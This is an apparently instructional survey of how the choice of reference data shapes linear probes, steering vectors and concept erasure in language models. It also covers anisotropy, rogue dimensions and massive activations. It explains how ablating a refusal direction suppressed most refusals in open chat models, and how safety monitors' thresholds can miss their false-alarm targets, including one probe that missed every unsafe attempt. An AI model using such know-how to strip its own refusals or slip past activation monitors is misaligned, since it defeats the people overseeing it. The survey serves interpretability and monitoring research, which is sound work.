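# How the choice of reference data shapes probes, steering and concept removal in language models

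## What reference data do when a safety direction is built

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers. One branch of AI safety research looks in these numbers, rather than in the text, for patterns that accompany a behaviour, such as refusing a request, deceiving the user, playing a persona or recognising that the conversation is a test. Researchers can then watch for a pattern, strengthen it or remove it. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) calls the watching "representation reading" and the changing "representation control". Some of these methods are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that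 Google DeepMind runs such detectors in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

Researchers find every such pattern by comparison. To find one for deception, they compare the numbers for deceptive text with those for some other text, which they have to choose. They also choose, often without saying so, the data that determine where zero lies, how large a difference must be to count as big, and when an alarm should go off. All of these are reference data, the examples against which researchers compute, remove or calibrate a pattern. The distribution they come from is the reference distribution. With different reference data, the same procedure can produce a different pattern, or an alarm that worked on one set of conversations can misfire on the next.

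### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token; call it h. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the running vector that carries information from layer to layer. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A researcher who adds a vector to the stream from outside is changing it the same way the layers do.

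An activation is also a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction w. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens directions to sliders, with each input moving the activation some distance along thousands of them at once.

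The methods below assume the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, but they need it to hold only for the concept at hand. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the hypothesis can be tested only for a specified model, location in the model, concept and distribution of data. They also distinguish two versions of it. In the first, a linear function can recover the concept from the activations. In the second, the model uses that representation to produce its output, which takes an intervention to show. The distribution of data matters most here, because showing that a direction separates true from false statements about cities doesn't show that it does so for statements about other topics.

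### Finding a direction, then reading, adding or removing it

The simplest recipe for a direction is the difference in means. Take examples with the property and examples without it (the two groups together form the contrast set), average the activations in each group, and subtract:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation with the property and μ₋ is the mean without it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed r at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction, which gave many candidates. They then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 prompts of each kind while changing little else.

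The direction can also be the axis along which the differences between paired examples vary most, or the weights of a trained classifier. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to prefer the mean. Suppose each example without the property has a partner with it, and we want a single vector that, when added to the first example's activation, lands as close as possible to the second's. The vector with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the paired differences, which equals the difference in means. This vector also did best in their tests on Llama-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, it brought accuracy to 90%, compared with 80% for the classifier's weights and 64% for the axis of greatest variation. However, the proof shows only that the mean is best for the given distribution of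 pairs, and Im and Li note that the vector's quality depends on the quality of those pairs.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. Its score and the probability it assigns to the property are

s = w·h + b,  P(property) = σ(s)

where b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception detectors, includes two of the usual ways to get w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels; the "mass-mean" probe sets w to the difference in means and trains nothing. Since a text has many tokens, someone also has to decide how to combine their scores, and the plainest probe that Kramár and colleagues test takes the average.

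*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at every token, in the layer it came from, and found that chat models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked to list the benefits of yoga, one model gave a refusal stating that yoga could be dangerous.

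*Directional ablation* removes the activation's component along a direction. With u the direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and token. It suppressed most refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The formula measures the component from the zero vector, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the result may not be a meaningful activation.

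*Concept erasure* starts from a stated goal: transform the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean activation. Many transformations meet that condition. Ablating the difference in means meets it too, at the layer and for the data that supplied the means. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least on average:

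h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the data's mean, m. It then applies W, a whitening map that gives the data equal variance in every direction and removes correlations between coordinates. P keeps the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation. Both m and W come from reference data, so "least" means least for that data.

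Success at one of these operations does not guarantee success at another. *The Steerable Self*, a comparison of interventions on personality traits in small Llama models, found that adding a difference-in-means vector shifted behaviour reliably, by about 25% in a judge's scores at the best layer. Neither steering with a probe's direction nor directional ablation shifted behaviour reliably, although all three methods peaked at the same layers.

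### Location, scale, contrast and calibration

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant and wants an alarm for deceptive answers. Its engineers collect deceptive answers, collect some other answers to compare them with, and record the activations. They then raise an alarm on a new answer with activation h whenever

(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) > τ

The superscript T marks a dot product, and the mean μ₊ describes the deceptive answers. Each of the other symbols needs reference data, and the engineers can choose the data for each one separately. The symbol m gives the *location*, Σ the *scale*, μ₋ the *contrast* and τ the *calibration*.

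Location is the mean activation that the engineers subtract, a step called centering. They can compute it from the comparison answers, all the assistant's traffic or general web text. The choice doesn't change a direction computed as a difference in means, because the same vector is subtracted from both groups. But it shifts every score by a constant, so a threshold set under one mean is wrong under another. If the engineers later want to remove the direction and see whether the assistant stops deceiving, the mean also determines which activation counts as neutral. The choice matters a good deal when there is only one group to average. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) built vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport. Without centering, all three promoted the same words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centering, the fantasy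 vector promoted "enchanted" and the sports vector "victorious". The raw averages had mostly reflected what activations have in common regardless of topic.

Σ is a covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies over a set of examples and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse discounts differences along directions in which those examples vary widely. For example, if the answers vary greatly in length and the activations reflect length, a difference between the groups along that direction should count for little. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use this correction in probes for true and false statements. They measure each group's variation around its own mean, which makes the probe a form of linear discriminant analysis. They recommend the correction only for new data from the same distribution as the training data, and elsewhere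 use the plain difference in means. The engineers' Σ likewise depends on which answers they measured.

The contrast is the set of examples chosen to represent text without the property. For dishonesty, honest answers to the same questions give one direction. Friendly small talk gives another, which will partly separate topics, such as complaints about invoices and chat about the weather. Sometimes the contrast is the whole definition. The "Assistant Axis" that Anthropic found in three open models is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over other personas, drawn from a set of 275 characters such as editor, jester and ghost, so a different set of characters could give a different axis. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has adopted when researchers extract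 the vector. Directions built from different data can still overlap. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived refusal directions from 11 groups of prompts and found them geometrically distinct, but ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal broadly, so they share a large common part.

The engineers still have to set the threshold τ. If they set it so that 1% of honest answers trigger the alarm, its value depends on which honest answers they use. Kramár and colleagues choose τ by minimising a weighted error on validation data that include ordinary user traffic. They weight a false alarm on that traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real requests are benign. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds on one validation split and warns that false-alarm rates on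 other test sets can therefore differ from the target.

An alarm threshold set on calibration data can miss its target false-alarm rate by a wide margin on new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored a tool-using agent for obedience to malicious instructions planted in its inputs. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that it scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC involves no threshold, so a good value doesn't show that the calibration data resemble the data in use. Certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence by Gao's method takes at least 59 independent benign cases from the distribution the alarm will face.

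### A two-coordinate example

A model whose activations have only two coordinates is enough to show what each choice does, and unlike a real model, we can work through it by hand. Suppose we have two equally large groups of examples, one with some concept and one without it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean activation with the concept, μ₊ | (51, 2.5) |
| Mean activation without it, μ₋ | (49, 1.5) |
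| Pooled mean, over both groups | (50, 2) |
| Pooled covariance | diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 |
| Difference in means, r | (2, 1) |

The pooled covariance describes how activations scatter around their own group's mean. Its diagonal entries are variances, so the standard deviation is 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The zeros off the diagonal mean that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The first coordinate is far from zero and varies widely, which crudely imitates the lopsided shape of real activation spaces. The table supplies a location, a scale and a contrast, but not τ, which would need scores from a further set of examples.

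## Anisotropy and rogue dimensions in transformer activations

*Anisotropy* means that activations are spread unevenly through the space instead of pointing equally in all directions. The two-coordinate example imitates this. The term covers three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

A *common offset* is a large vector that nearly all activations share, which places them to one side of zero. One measure of it is the typical distance of an activation from the mean, divided by the length of the mean. A small ratio indicates a large offset. The more common measure is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of tokens. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Random pairs would average about 0 if activations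 were spread evenly around zero, and an offset moves that average towards 1.

*Concentrated variance* means that activations differ from one another mainly along a few directions. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Concentration is measured by how many of these components it takes to reach, say, 90% of the variance. An offset shared by all activations doesn't affect the count, because the analysis subtracts the mean first.

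*Extreme coordinates* are entries of the activation vector that are far larger in size than the median entry. A *rogue dimension* is a coordinate whose large mean or variance dominates similarity measures. A large mean creates a common offset, while a large variance concentrates the variance in that coordinate. A common offset can also be spread across thousands of coordinates, with none standing out.

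### How one coordinate can dominate a cosine

Take the activations (60, 3) and (40, 1) from the two-coordinate example. Their cosine is

(60 × 40 + 3 × 1) / (√3609 × √1601) ≈ 0.9997

The first coordinate supplies 2,400 of the 2,403 in the numerator. Changing the 3 to −3 would lower the cosine only to 0.997, so the second coordinate barely affects it. Subtracting the pooled mean, (50, 2), turns the activations into (10, 1) and (−10, −1) and changes their cosine from nearly 1 to exactly −1.

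Subtracting the mean leaves the coordinates' variances unequal. If the mean is (50, 2), the vectors (60, 3) and (60, 1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, although they lie on opposite sides of the mean in the second coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, 10 and 1, gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that safety researchers often compare token activations by cosine similarity, and warns that minor changes in formatting can shift the result.

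### Rogue dimensions in early transformers

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) introduced the term "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*, a study of four small transformers from 2018 and 2019: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each model and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Because a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, they could compute how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

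A large but constant coordinate would raise every cosine by a similar amount and leave the differences between pairs informative. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's eleventh layer and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer, compared with 99.8% for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. So in the late layers of some transformers, one of 768 coordinates largely determined which tokens counted as similar.

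Rogue dimensions in all four models responded strongly to full stops, to position 0 (the first token of the input), or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens at position 0 was above 0.99. Between tokens at other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the cosines with human ratings of word similarity. They *standardized* the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over a corpus. This improved agreement with the human ratings in nearly every layer, apart from BERT's early ones. After standardizing, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones or better, although earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers lose much of the information about word meaning. Subtracting the mean alone also helped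 in most models, but it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance, as in the (60, 3) and (60, 1) case.

### Token frequency

Activations in some of these coordinates also vary with how common a word is. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) selected coordinates for both their size and the damage done by removing them. BERT has two, 308 and 381. With both removed, its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates made no difference. Activation size in these coordinates correlated with how often the current token occurs in the training data. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for 308.

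In newer models, outlier coordinates are also linked to the token the model is about to produce. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size across inputs was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer, which gave between 4 and 36 per model. Pythia-12B, an open research model, has 36. Setting them to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of distinct tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those 36 coordinates and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. They conclude that the outliers push the model towards common words unless the other coordinates outweigh them.

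The pattern has exceptions. Removing the outliers barely changed the accuracy of OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and it made the predictions of Stable-12B less varied. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicts common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model and how each group selected outliers. Either way, a corpus full of common words and one full of rare technical terms can have different means in these coordinates for reasons unrelated to any concept under study.

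### Massive activations and the start token

A *massive activation* is a single value in an activation vector that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) apply this definition, taken from earlier work, to a wide range of models. The outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied are extreme for most inputs. Massive activations are larger still but occur on only a few tokens, typically the first token of the input, delimiters such as full stops, and words with little meaning of their own. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0, before every text.

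*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces these values in LLaMA2-7B to unusually large weights in the second layer, which produce them in coordinates 1415 and 2533. The values persist through the middle layers, and the last layers cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. Until then, they affect attention, the operation through which a token's activation takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on. Massive activations cause heads to put much of this weight on the start token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The vectors that heads copy from such tokens are small, so a head with most of its weight there adds little to the residual stream. An and colleagues interpret this as a way to reduce the head's contribution when it isn't needed.

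Position 0 receives 40% of attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, 49% in Qwen-3-14B and 65% in two Llama 3 models, averaged over heads and common tokens (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*).

Owen and colleagues tested how much models depend on massive activations. At the layer where these activations first appear, the researchers set them to either zero or their average. They then measured the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions.

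| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the values to zero destroyed the performance of some models and hardly affected others. Replacing them with their average did no measurable harm to any of these five models, so in them the values work as constants that don't depend on the text. Owen and colleagues computed the averages from 100 samples of a different corpus. They used one average for starting tokens and another for all other tokens, because the values in the two groups differ so much in size that a single average would have fitted neither.

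### Offset and variance in newer models

The common offset grows with depth. Adler and colleagues computed the mean activation of each of the 1,000 most common tokens in web text, then averaged those means. The length of this overall mean rose from 35 after GPT-2's first layer to 379 after its last. In Gemma-2-2B it rose from 25 at the input to 424. The distance from a token's mean to the overall mean was about 0.8 times that length for most of GPT-2's depth, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. In Gemma-2-2B the ratio fell from about 3 at the input to between 0.6 and 0.7 in the deeper layers. Some of the offset's growth follows from the architecture. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) explains that in the standard design each layer rescales what it reads from the residual stream but adds its output without rescaling, so activations get longer from layer to layer.

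Models differ much more in how concentrated their variance is. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded activations at English words in ordinary sentences and counted the principal components needed to reach a given share of the variance. In the middle layer of each model they found:

| Model | Coordinates | 50% of variance | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
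| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |

Li and Subramani found extreme coordinates where one component was enough. The largest values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. But Owen and colleagues also found massive activations in Llama models, and zeroing them ruined the models' performance. Part of the difference between Qwen and Llama may therefore come from which tokens were sampled. Llama models normally receive a BOS token before the text, which would carry the massive activations but be left out of a sample of words. Qwen2.5 normally receives no BOS token, so the first word of a sentence is at position 0. Li and Subramani didn't test this explanation.

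The same distinction would reconcile their result with *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which argues that massive activations dominate the length of an activation but add little variance, because they stay nearly constant across inputs. They are nearly constant across texts at the same position, but they differ enormously between the start token and an ordinary token. This difference adds variance when a sample pools all positions, but usually not when it takes only the last token of each prompt, because such a sample rarely contains start tokens.

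Language models can also have more extreme coordinates than the two with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Adler and colleagues counted a coordinate as rogue if its typical size at some layer exceeded 15 times the median. They found 10 in GPT-2, 25 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 in Qwen-3-14B, which is about 1% or fewer of each model's coordinates.

When variance is uneven across dimensions, a cosine has to be further from zero to be surprising. If vectors in 4,096 dimensions pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine of two unrelated ones would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.033 for the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream on different tokens. The vectors from any one layer cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions, so larger cosines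 occur by chance more often. A cosine of −0.1 is thus about three standard deviations from chance instead of six. A claim that two safety directions overlap needs a similar baseline, taken from real activations.

### Artifact or function

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations and rogue dimensions are by-products of how people build and train transformers, or something the models need.

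Timkey and van Schijndel provided early evidence for the by-product view. They found that zeroing any one of the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affected the models' predictions. Owen and colleagues also found models in which zeroing does little harm, and they found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. An and colleagues attribute the outliers to the rule that attention weights must sum to 1, and report that designing models to avoid these outliers makes training faster. But Owen and colleagues found that one such remedy, adding explicit bias terms to attention, is ineffective in some models unless combined with other changes.

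By contrast, removing rogue dimensions lowers performance in BERT, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and Macocco and colleagues describe their role in predicting common words. Rogue dimensions can also carry information about the input. Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variance in activations comes from which token the model is reading. A few layers into Gemma-2-2B, this share fell from 52% in the raw activations to 32% once every coordinate had equal weight, because the high-variance coordinates were the ones that distinguish tokens. At GPT-2's input, equal weighting instead raised the share from 40% to 90%, so the rogue dimensions there were obscuring token information.

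*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests one version of the by-product view, that massive activations arise because a single residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the answer. Vemula trained models with two streams. Layers could overwrite the first but only add to the second, and the model produced its output from the second alone. If the explanation were right, the second stream should have had no massive activations. In a model with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate in that stream was only 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer. But it was 3.4 times as large on the start token as over all tokens, and this ratio rose to 4.7 when Vemula penalised additions to the stream more heavily. Vemula concludes that massive activations are probably functional, since the model rebuilt them in the stream it used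 to produce its output.

The experiment counts against the crowding explanation, but it doesn't show that models need the feature. Vemula also trained a standard transformer that rescales the vectors attention compares. That model's largest coordinate was 6.8 times the median and was smaller on the start token than elsewhere. Its perplexity was about the same. The models were also small, and those with 290 million parameters predicted text worse than those with 160 million (a perplexity of about 56 against 41).

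Both views can be right, because a trained model may depend on a feature that different training would have made unnecessary. For a researcher who has to monitor or steer an existing model, that dependence matters more than whether different training could have avoided it. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, the massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but zeroing them destroys the model's performance.

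### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

The evidence suggests that much anisotropy comes from training and could be avoided. The clearest case is that of output embeddings. A model has one of these vectors for each token, and it scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with that token's vector. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, report that the anisotropy of these embeddings is mostly an offset they all share, and that they spread almost evenly around their own centre. Earlier work that the paper builds on traces the offset to Adam, the usual training algorithm, and specifically to the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to set the size of each step.

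The mean output embedding has no effect on what the model predicts. If e is a token's output embedding, h the final activation and μ the mean embedding, the token's score is e·h. Subtracting μ from every embedding lowers every score by μ·h, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between scores. Stollenwerk and colleagues kept the mean at or near zero throughout training in models of 16 to 221 million parameters, and training became more stable at high learning rates. The result shows that models don't need this kind of anisotropy, but it doesn't establish the same for anisotropy in the residual stream.

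*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) proposes that training updates favour directions along which activations already vary, most strongly for frequent tokens, and that this bias carries over from layer to layer through the residual stream. The derivation holds only for early training. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) suggests that anisotropy may be weaker in models whose attention can also use later tokens. It found that cosine similarity between words in Llama models rises sharply at the second layer and then falls.

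Anisotropy also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a model that carries a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats and quantum mechanics, Mamba's final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's token outputs for each sentence instead gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.453, so how anisotropic a model appears can depend heavily on which vectors researchers measure.

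### What enters the mean and the covariance

A rare token with an extreme value can dominate reference statistics. Suppose a coordinate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens, and equals A = 1,000 on start tokens, which make up a share p = 0.01 of the data. Then

mean = pA = 10

variance = p(1 − p)A² + (1 − p) ≈ 9,901

Without the start tokens, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Start tokens make up only one token in a hundred, but including them shifts the mean by ten times the standard deviation of the other tokens and multiplies the variance by almost 10,000.

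The same arithmetic can add a spurious component to a difference in means. Suppose a researcher averages over all tokens, and the prompts with the property are 50 tokens long while those without it are 100. Start tokens then make up 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the group means in this coordinate are 20 and 10. The resulting direction has a component of 10 that reflects only prompt length. Full stops and other punctuation can cause a milder version of this if one group has shorter sentences.

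Chat-template tokens, the markers that a chat model's software inserts around each message, raise a similar problem. None of the studies above isolates them, but they are delimiters and are the same in every conversation. If a ten-token request has ten template tokens around it, half of the tokens being averaged are template tokens. A mean over chat prompts can therefore differ from a mean over web text even if the subject matter is the same.

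The first token's activation can be large enough to change a study's result. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measures how much of a model's depth the residual stream effectively uses and compares it with a reference value. Gemma-3-12B was the only model above the reference, by 17%. At layer 7, its first-token activation was 11 times as long as normal. When the study left out the first token, scaled all activations to equal length or removed the top principal components, Gemma-3-12B fell below the reference like the other models, by 27% to 42%.

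The subject matter of the corpus has a separate effect. Adler and colleagues recorded each model's average attention patterns on one corpus and used them to predict the mean activations of common tokens on another, treating position 0 separately. For GPT-2 on web text, the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.910 with the true means, after centering, when the patterns came from the same web text. The similarity was 0.900 with patterns from a different web crawl and 0.826 with patterns from books published before 1919. Running each token through the model with no surrounding text gave 0.799, so patterns from the old books improved on this baseline by only about a quarter as much as patterns from the same web text.

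A mean and covariance computed without start tokens describe ordinary tokens well but do not describe start tokens at all. A monitor that scores text token by token must therefore skip position 0 or keep separate statistics for it, as Owen and colleagues did with their averages.

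## Centering: which mean is subtracted

Subtracting the same vector from every activation shifts the origin without changing the differences or distances between activations. The choice of mean therefore matters only if a later calculation depends on where the origin is.

### What a shift of origin changes

Let m be any fixed vector, and replace every activation h with h − m. A difference in means stays the same, because m cancels. So does a covariance matrix, which averages products of deviations from the data's own mean, because that mean moves along with the data. In a linear probe, the constant b absorbs the shift:

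w·(h − m) + b = w·h + (b − w·m)

Training therefore finds the same w with or without centering, as long as b can take any value. If the software fixes b at zero or penalises large values, w depends on m.

Other calculations measure from zero. One is a vector built from a single group's mean, which changes from μ₊ to μ₊ − m. In the two-coordinate example, μ₊ is (51, 2.5), so its second coordinate is only a twentieth of its first. Subtracting the pooled mean, (50, 2), gives (1, 0.5), which points exactly along the difference in means, (2, 1). This holds for any two groups. If a share p of the examples have the concept,

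μ₊ − [pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋] = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

Subtracting the mean of unrelated data does not guarantee this. If that mean were (47, 2), the result would be (4, 0.5), which points mostly along the first coordinate.

Cosine similarity also depends on which mean is subtracted. Subtracting a mean m from two activations h₁ and h₂ changes their dot product to h₁·h₂ − m·(h₁ + h₂) + m·m, and it changes their lengths as well.

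Principal component analysis usually subtracts the mean first. Without that step, it uses the average of hhᵀ over the activations h, which equals Σ + μμᵀ, where Σ is their covariance and μ is their mean. If μ is long compared with the spread of the activations, the first component points almost along μ and describes what the activations have in common. Through most of GPT-2, the spread is 0.8 times the mean's length, so the mean accounts for roughly 1/(1 + 0.8²), or 61%, of the average squared length.

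In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, a model that generates text and images with the same weights. At its middle layers, the cosine between two random activations is about 0.75 if they come from the same medium and about 0.65 if one comes from text and the other from an image. They therefore subtracted the overall mean before comparing activations. Their steering vectors didn't need this correction because each is a difference between paired examples from one medium, so that medium's offset cancels. The average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Even so, the happy-minus-sad vectors from text and from images had a cosine of 0.47, against a chance level of about ±0.03.

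### Mean-centring: subtracting the mean of general text

Someone who wants a steering vector for fantasy can collect fantasy stories, but there is no obvious opposite to compare them with. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* proposes subtracting the mean of general text instead. It treats the activation for example i as a sum of three parts:

hᵢ = αᵢf + c + vᵢ

Here f is the behaviour that the examples display, c is an offset common to all the model's activations (the paper calls it the bias), and vᵢ is noise specific to each example. If the noise averages to zero, the mean over many examples approaches αf + c, where α is the average of the αᵢ. The paper estimates c as the mean over the model's training corpus, and subtracting it leaves αf. In the experiments, the corpus was a sample of 200 web texts of under 500 tokens each.

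This step turned three vectors promoting words like "enormous" into separate vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport. In GPT-2 Small, the centered vectors also steered stories from one genre towards another, making words typical of the new genre more common and words typical of the old one less common.

The researchers then tried the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using six simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They averaged activations over prompts that demonstrated a task and added the result to the model's activations on a prompt with no demonstrations. At layer 15, average accuracy was 29.2% without centering and 45.7% with it. Most of the gain came from the country-capital and English-to-French translation tasks.

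Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the test with a reference mean built the same way, choosing the best layer and strength for each method. They also tested conceptors. A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the activation, keeping the directions in which a task's activations are large and shrinking the rest. Accuracy on GPT-J was:

| Task | Added vector | Added vector, centered | Conceptor | Conceptor, centered |
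|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

A little algebra suggests why centering helps added vectors so much more. Write an activation as c + x, where x is everything particular to the current text. Adding the uncentered vector with strength β gives

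(1 + β)c + x + βαf

Postmus and Abreu found that a strength of 2 was enough to reach peak accuracy on every GPT-J task, and at that strength adding the uncentered vector triples the offset. The next layer rescales its input, so a larger offset shrinks the parts that represent the text and the task. A conceptor doesn't add another copy of the offset, which would explain why it gains little from centering.

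The weak point of mean-centring is the assumption that general text supplies c and nothing else. Web pages have content of their own, so their mean is really c + g, where g is the average effect of that content. The target examples, in turn, share more than the behaviour. If s stands for everything else they have in common, the centered vector is

αf + s − g

Averaging more examples removes whatever varies between them, but not s, the part they share. GPT-3.5 wrote all the fantasy stories, with instructions to use no more than ten lines, so the fantasy vector may partly represent short stories by GPT-3.5. In the GPT-J tasks, Postmus and Abreu took activations at the last token of each prompt, which was always a colon, but their reference mean came from ordinary web text. The resulting vector therefore keeps whatever is specific to colons.

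Centering didn't help at every layer of GPT-J. The researchers expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict where it helped. Average cosine similarity indicates how large the offset is, but not how well 200 web texts estimate it or how much later layers depend on it, and either could matter more than its size.

### A neutral set or the mean of all classes

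Research on emotions shows how much the reference mean can change, because different groups have built similar vectors with different baselines. Suppose the mean activation for stories about emotion e is

μₑ = c + s + a + dₑ

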